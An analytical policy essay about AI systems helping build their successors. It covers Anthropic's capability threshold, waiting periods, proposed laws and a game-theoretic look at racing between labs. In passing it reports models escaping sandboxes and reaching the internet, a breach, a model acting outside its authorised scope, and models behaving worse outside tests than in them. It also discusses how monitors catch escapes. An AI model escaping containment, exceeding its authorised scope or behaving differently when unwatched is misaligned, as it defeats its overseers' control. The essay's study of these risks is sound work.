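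With such a blunt instrument, asking whether the best estimate is above or below 2 is the wrong approach. What matters is how likely a crossing has to be before the company acts. Let *p* be that probability, *F* the cost of strengthening safeguards too early and *M* the cost of doing it too late. Acting now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is better when

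*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If acting too late is nine times as bad as acting too early, Anthropic should act once the probability that the threshold has been met passes 10%. Researchers who lean towards "not yet" could easily put that probability at 30%. By this rule, Anthropic should have treated the threshold as met in July, even if it probably wasn't.

The November determination came closer to this approach. According to the filing, it is "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold by itself, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because only the second is about a single model, while the first is about the direction of research. Using forecasts as evidence is sensible because benchmark scores show an acceleration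 only after the research behind it is finished.

However, outsiders can't see the forecast, so they can't check it. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic didn't let it publish, and Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who didn't follow the prospectus could have missed the news.

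The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic assessed its threshold in time. If it crossed the threshold on 15 July, it took almost 17 weeks to say so and was training new models in the meantime. If it crossed later, or still hasn't, the forecast worked as intended. This was a fairly favourable case, with a written definition, private data and outside reviewers. It would be harder to tell whether safeguards had met a threshold for sufficiency, because there is no agreed measure of it.

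### What result would make a developer stop?

Tests are much better at showing that safeguards are insufficient than at showing that they suffice. One escape that no monitor catches refutes the claim that monitors catch them all, while a thousand successful catches don't prove it. The second half of the precondition view therefore makes most sense as a search for failures, with an agreement to stop when one turns up. A company could write such an agreement before it sees the results:

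| Result | What it would mean | Response fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| In a staged attack, a model escapes and the monitors miss it | Two layers have failed together | Pause similar runs until a repaired system passes |
| Reviewers miss more planted faults than the safety case allows | The evidence no longer supports the claim | Reduce the agents' work to what people can check |
| A model behaves much worse in real work than in tests | Its test results are unreliable | Discard them and withdraw its permissions |
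| The best capability tests saturate | No one can tell whether the assumptions still hold | Treat the capability threshold as met |

All of these results could occur without a disaster. The last one had already occurred at Anthropic by August, when the company responded by expressing less confidence. An agreement like this would have required it to strengthen its safeguards then.

OpenAI's record is some evidence that a developer will act on bad results. After the July breach, it paused training and restructured its research systems, and in the autumn it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In September, when a model in training reached the live internet, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring caught what the sandbox had failed to prevent, as layered safeguards are supposed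 to do. Still, most of these decisions followed real incidents rather than failed tests, and a pause is easier to justify after a public embarrassment than after a bad internal test result.

Anthropic's response to its threshold is less clear. In the filing, it says only that it is "evaluating the implications". Its policy includes plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic aims to harden its internal systems by July 2027, about eight months after the filing. Rodriguez wants it to do what it said it would do at this point, including making its security strong enough to stop the best-resourced hackers.

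Anthropic has a strong commercial reason not to stop because of a test result. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A company in that position can respond to a bad result by questioning the test, and with measurements this uncertain it will usually find something to question. Days before its shares began trading, however, Anthropic announced that it had crossed its own threshold, even though its model-by-model assessment would have let it delay the announcement.

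Outsiders would also struggle to confirm that a company had acted. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it postponed, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is ready. The writer still believes that Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check the dates, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that their access still depends on company policy. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* adds that in August the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the risk report but didn't.

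The default when nobody makes a decision matters a great deal. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a run pauses when a serious alert goes unanswered, so someone has to take responsibility for restarting it. The wording Zinner quotes for Anthropic's threshold includes no similar default, and research can continue while the company considers what crossing the threshold means. A safety case could also make stopping the default, with permission to continue lapsing at each new generation unless the developer renews the evidence.

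## What is required before AI may build its successor, and does it survive competition?

As of the end of November 2026, no US federal law stops a company from using a new AI model to build the next one. The companies have set their own limits, which they can change, and stricter limits have only been proposed.

| Measure | Status | Who could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's goals for security and internal monitoring | Part of its policy | Anthropic |
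| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | In force | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's delay of its next training run | Lasts until January 2027 or later | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pause of September 2026 | Possibly over | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary | Each company that signed |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Amodei's proposal for a law | Congress |
| Ban on superintelligence | A bill in Congress | Congress |

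### Anthropic's limits on itself

Anthropic's policy ties its goals for security and internal monitoring to the point at which research moves twice as fast, and the company says it has reached that point. It has committed to pursuing these goals, but not to meeting them before its models take on more of the research.

Anthropic has changed firmer commitments before. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4, its fourth level of safeguards, by the time it had a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it hadn't fully kept the promise. Anthropic replied that its 2024 revision of the policy described which capabilities would require ASL-4. But that revision left out the detailed "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had promised.

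Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is understandable, since a pause does less good if an equally capable rival carries on. But this means the pledge doesn't apply when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

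The newest limit is a waiting period. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research on future models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety work is exempt. The Straits Times reports that Amodei may lengthen the period over time.

Anthropic has also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. Amodei says no incident prompted this. The company also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. The pause in releases is less of a sacrifice because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, as *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, points out.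 The limit on internal use matters more for RSI, because a model can do research without being released.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses have mostly come after something went wrong. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August, after the escape that led to the Hugging Face breach, the company paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

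The September pause was broader, covering the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish report, links it to a series of security incidents, including unauthorised access to government websites. It was still unclear at the end of November whether the pause had ended.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. But shelving a product doesn't by itself prevent the company from using the model in its own research.

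### What a waiting period buys

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares a waiting period to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which absorb neutrons to keep the chain reaction from running away. The waiting period would keep the self-improvement loop from speeding up out of control and give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next.

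Suppose that each generation takes 60 days of work and the wait comes on top. With a wait of *w* days, a company completes

365 / (60 + *w*)

generations a year. The first column of results below uses this formula. The second assumes that AI keeps speeding up the research, so that the work takes 60 days for the first generation, then 30, 15 and 7.5. The third is the ceiling that the wait imposes even if the work takes no time at all.

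| Waiting period | Generations a year at a steady pace | Days until a fourth generation may join the research, if the work halves each time | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 113 | No limit |
| 14 days | 4.9 | 169 | 26 |
| 60 days | 3.0 | 353 | 6 |
| 90 days | 2.4 | 473 | 4 |

If progress is steady, Anthropic's 14-day wait removes about one generation a year, while a 90-day wait removes more than half. The wait makes a bigger difference if progress compounds. People would then have over 15 months to deal with four generations under the 90-day rule, instead of less than four months without a rule. The 14-day rule also limits the pace, but only to 26 generations a year, which is far more than anyone could check properly.

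The table overstates the delay, because the company can keep using its previous model during the wait. If that model works half as fast as the new one, it does seven days of the new model's work in a 14-day wait, so a generation takes 67 days instead of 74. With a 90-day wait, a generation takes 105 days instead of 150, and the company completes 3.5 generations a year rather than 2.4. A waiting period therefore slows a company less if its older models are already good at research.

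A delay also has to be long enough for people to find problems. OpenAI needed about eight weeks from the first warning to work out what its agents were doing, so a 14-day wait would have ended about six weeks before the discovery and a 60-day wait a few days after it. METR's study at Anthropic took eleven weeks, though it measured the speed of research rather than vetting a single model. By either standard, two weeks is enough time for a set of prepared tests but little else.

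Exempting safety work from the rule is sensible, since a stronger model may find flaws that a weaker one misses. But much research is hard to classify. Faster code for running experiments helps capabilities researchers as much as safety researchers, and a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell. If project managers classify their own projects, the exemption may grow to include capabilities work.

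Small upgrades are another way around a waiting period. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report, Amodei's legal version would apply to frontier models with substantially higher capabilities. Ten updates that each improve a model by 5% might all be exempt, even though together they improve it by 63%. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a waiting period, not with the last update. They would also need to cover partly trained versions, or a company could use one before the waiting period starts.

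### The proposals for new laws

The waiting period is one of five principles for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November. Common Dreams summarises them roughly as follows:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
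4. A powerful new model may not help to develop its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days. (An agency could extend this considerably.)
5. Companies meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance further.

The fifth principle comes closest to the precondition view. Under a threshold, the company must wait until it has the required safeguards, whereas a waiting period ends on a fixed date unless the agency intervenes, even if people still don't understand the model. But a threshold requires a reliable test of whether safeguards are sufficient, and nobody has one yet.

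OpenAI published its own ideas a few hours later in *People must remain in control of the future*. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which would loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, explains their concern that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability, and the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman do not specify who would enforce these rules.

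*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and procedures for reviewing models. A company that broke the law could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

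The bill would immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans", Casar says in a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The middle degree of RSI, in which AI does most of the work under supervision, might break such a rule, depending on how the agency read "instead of". The definition of superintelligence is just as hard to apply. Existing models already match people on many tasks, so a court might have to decide how many tasks make a "broad range".

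Compared with these, the White House accord requires little. Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei counts it as support for steps similar to embedded evaluators. But nobody can enforce it in court, or the process that Trump set up by executive order in June, in which developers may share models with the government before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes that process as voluntary.

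Binding rules have a somewhat better chance from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. They have promised to act on AI but may face resistance from the White House (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence looks less likely to pass than Amodei's principles. In September, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) described the bill's chances as slim, even though several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it.

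### Too weak, or a gift to the incumbents?

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, told TechCrunch that Amodei's waiting periods were "too fast". Common Dreams quotes him arguing that the proposals would let companies come dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing in them would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Yoon is right about the minimum the plan guarantees, because a 60-day wait still allows three generations a year at a steady pace and up to six if research gets much faster. But the government could slow companies much more by using its powers under the plan to extend the wait or block a model.

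thezvi doubts that risk assessments and audits will have "teeth". A company that wants to satisfy a reporting rule without changing its behaviour can usually find a way. thezvi's example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept another for its own decisions. The remedy would be to attach consequences to a bad report, for instance that the model may not be used for research until the auditor is satisfied.

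Anthropic's lobbying raises a further doubt. According to Charlie Bullock, the one federal bill it has supported was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. In his essay, Amodei takes nearly the opposite position. He wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can add to, and says complying with it shouldn't protect companies from being sued for harm. The next bill Anthropic supports will show which position it really holds.

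Other critics want the government to pause AI development first and refine the rules later. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the United States could require companies to slow down now, with almost no preparation. The first of its four options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. More elaborate rules could follow, and these would be better if officials carried them out well. This reverses the usual order, in which companies continue until the regulator is ready. A pause would give the regulator time to build tests, but it would give up a great deal if the risks turned out to be small.

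Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, makes the opposite complaint, that such rules would protect the largest companies. In Freedom Bunker's account, he argues that rules written for developers with large legal teams let those developers shape the rules and "close the club behind them". He also calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could switch it off.

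The first point applies more to audits than to the waiting period. A start-up whose models are well behind the frontier wouldn't have to wait, and the leaders would lose the most time. But a newcomer that did reach the frontier would need expensive safety assessments and might have to meet standards based on its competitors' methods. The point about officials seems stronger. An agency that can extend a wait indefinitely could favour one company or punish another for its politics. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring published reasons and allowing appeals, though both would slow the agency.

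A different weakness of voluntary limits is that they slow only the companies that adopt them. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its training run. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. That same month, Sanders's office complained that no leading company had taken meaningful steps to back its promises to pause. That criticism is no longer entirely fair to Anthropic or OpenAI, but neither has got its rivals to follow.

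### What it costs to wait alone

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic is three months ahead, six weeks is about half its lead.

A repeated wait has a cumulative cost. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a rival, or about three 60-day generations. Both need 60 days of work for each generation, but only the leader waits:

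| The leader's waiting period | Time until the rival catches up |
|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 years and 7 months |
| 60 days | 12 months |
| 90 days | 10 months |

If the lead is three months, all of these times are half as long. A leading company could therefore keep its lead for a while with a 14-day wait, but would soon lose it with a 90-day one. This may be why Anthropic adopted a much shorter period than its chief executive recommends for everyone. The Straits Times interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors to keep up.

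Losing the lead is bad for safety if the rival is careless, or if the leader responds by dropping its waiting period, as Anthropic's February change suggests it might. If the rival is equally careful, the outcome may be much the same, only later.

### Two companies and a button

In Conitzer's game, a player that starts RSI gains 1 and, if the risks add up, each start costs both players *r*. Your own results are then:

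| | The other starts | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| You start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| You wait | −*r* | 0 |

In both columns, starting beats waiting by 1 − *r*, so a player does better to start if *r* is below 1 and to wait if it is above 1. But if *r* is between 1/2 and 1, both players start and each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative, so they end up worse off than if both had waited. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

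Now take one company that waits while its rival starts:

| Damage *r* | If it waits | If it also starts | What this means for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −1/4 | +1/2 | It gives up a good outcome for little protection. |
| 3/4 | −3/4 | −1/2 | It pays 1/4 to spare its rival damage of 3/4. |
| 3/2 | −3/2 | −2 | It is right to wait, though its rival's choice still hurts it. |

In the first case, a law that made both companies wait would leave them worse off if they had judged the risk correctly. In the second, the law would help both, and they could sincerely ask for it while still racing. Altman and Amodei's support for common rules fits this case well, but it doesn't prove that they see the risk this way. In the third, a company that understood the risk would stop without a law.

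The picture changes if the risks don't add up. Perhaps any RSI process would end in disaster, or none would, and people don't know which. A second start would then add no danger to the first. With *r* at 3/2, your results are:

| | The other starts | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| You start | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| You wait | −3/2 | 0 |

Now each player's best choice is to do what the other does. "Both wait" is stable, because a player who starts alone lowers their payoff from 0 to −1/2. "Both start" is also stable, because a player who stops alone lowers their payoff from −1/2 to −3/2. Conitzer thinks this resembles a common argument for RSI, that others will do it anyway, so one may as well have the benefits.

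Conitzer illustrates this with two neighbours who like candles and share a house whose builders may have used extremely flammable materials. If the house is flammable, one candle will burn down all of it, so neither neighbour is any safer for giving up candles unless the other does too. It still seems crazy for both to keep lighting them, and he suggests that only habit could lead them to do so. For years they lit tiny candles and nothing happened. Then the shops sold only very large ones, and each neighbour expected the other to carry on as before. AI companies may likewise be bringing the habits of ordinary AI development to a much more dangerous project.

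Expectations matter a lot in this version. Suppose you think the other will start with probability *q*. Starting gives you −1/2 in any case, and waiting gives you −3/2 × *q* on average, so you should start if *q* is above 1/3. Even a fairly unlikely rival can set off the race. For other values of *r* above 1, the dividing line is

*q* = 1 − 1/*r*

If *r* is 10, you should wait unless you are more than 90% sure that the other side will start. So the argument "they will do it anyway" gets weaker the more dangerous you think RSI is, because a small chance that everyone holds back becomes more valuable.

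The truth is probably between the two versions, as Conitzer thinks. The risk of theft mostly adds up across companies, since each company's weights are a separate target. The risk that current training methods produce misaligned AI is largely shared, since the companies use similar methods. If your rival has already started and *r* is 3/2, starting too makes sense only if it would add less than two thirds of the damage that a first start causes.

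The game is much simpler than reality, where companies don't press a button once and a process that someone starts may fizzle out. Some people at the FAR.AI event, including Geoffrey Irving, rejected the comparison with a Prisoner's Dilemma. But Conitzer points out that people can turn a gradual process into a sharp decision by defining a red line. A waiting period does this on a small scale, because someone has to decide, on a known date, to let the new model begin its research.

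### What an agreement would need

OpenAI's Altman told staff in September that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expects agreement to be difficult. OpenAI says it has to make such decisions without knowing whether others apply comparable standards.

In the version of the game where risks are shared, verification mainly needs to reassure each side that the other will wait. With *r* at 3/2, inspections that lower the suspected chance of cheating from 50% to 20% are enough to make waiting the better choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, verification must also make each company expect a penalty for cheating, because a company gains 1/4 by starting even if it is certain that the other will wait. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be larger than 1/2,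 which is twice the gain from cheating.

Checking a promise not to release a model is easy, since everyone can see what is on sale. A waiting period is much harder to check because it concerns what a model does inside the company. Evaluators embedded there could examine records of which model worked on which project, provided the company can't alter the records.

A capability threshold also needs a common measure. OpenAI prefers perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. The measure is simple, but OpenAI's Pachocki admits that values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become a much better researcher while its perplexity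 barely changed. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published values come from internal code, so outsiders can't confirm them.

An American law would solve the problem between American companies but leave China free to continue. On the assumptions above, a 90-day wait before each generation in the United States alone would use up a six-month lead in ten months. That is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and may need more than 60 days for each generation. For this reason, Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips while seeking a safety agreement with China. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes and that this weakens the objection to a pause.

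Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for international coordination. The company named two conditions: the leading laboratories must take part, and they must be able to show credibly that they have slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he doesn't consider this a genuine call to slow down. Whatever Anthropic's motives, its conditions are right, but the comparison with missiles is optimistic, because inspectors can count missiles, while a data centre that trains a successor may look from outside just like one that answers customers' questions.

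The two governments have so far agreed on a more modest measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced after China's president visited in September. Amodei praises the hotline, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* similarly calls for common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. These measures would help each side learn from the other's failures, and might keep one from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack. But they wouldn't reveal whether either side was secretly letting AI build its successor.

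Any agreement also depends on secure weights, because a thief could use a stolen model to catch up while everyone else is waiting. The United States and China would each want to know that the other was restraining its companies and that spies couldn't steal its own models. These aims partly conflict, since a foreign inspector with enough access to confirm that no model is building its successor may also have enough to steal one. The safest inspections would rely on evidence that reveals little about the models, such as the number of chips in a building and their electricity use. These figures could expose a huge undeclared training run, but would be unlikely to expose a few hundred agents secretly doing research on chips that the company had declared as serving customers.
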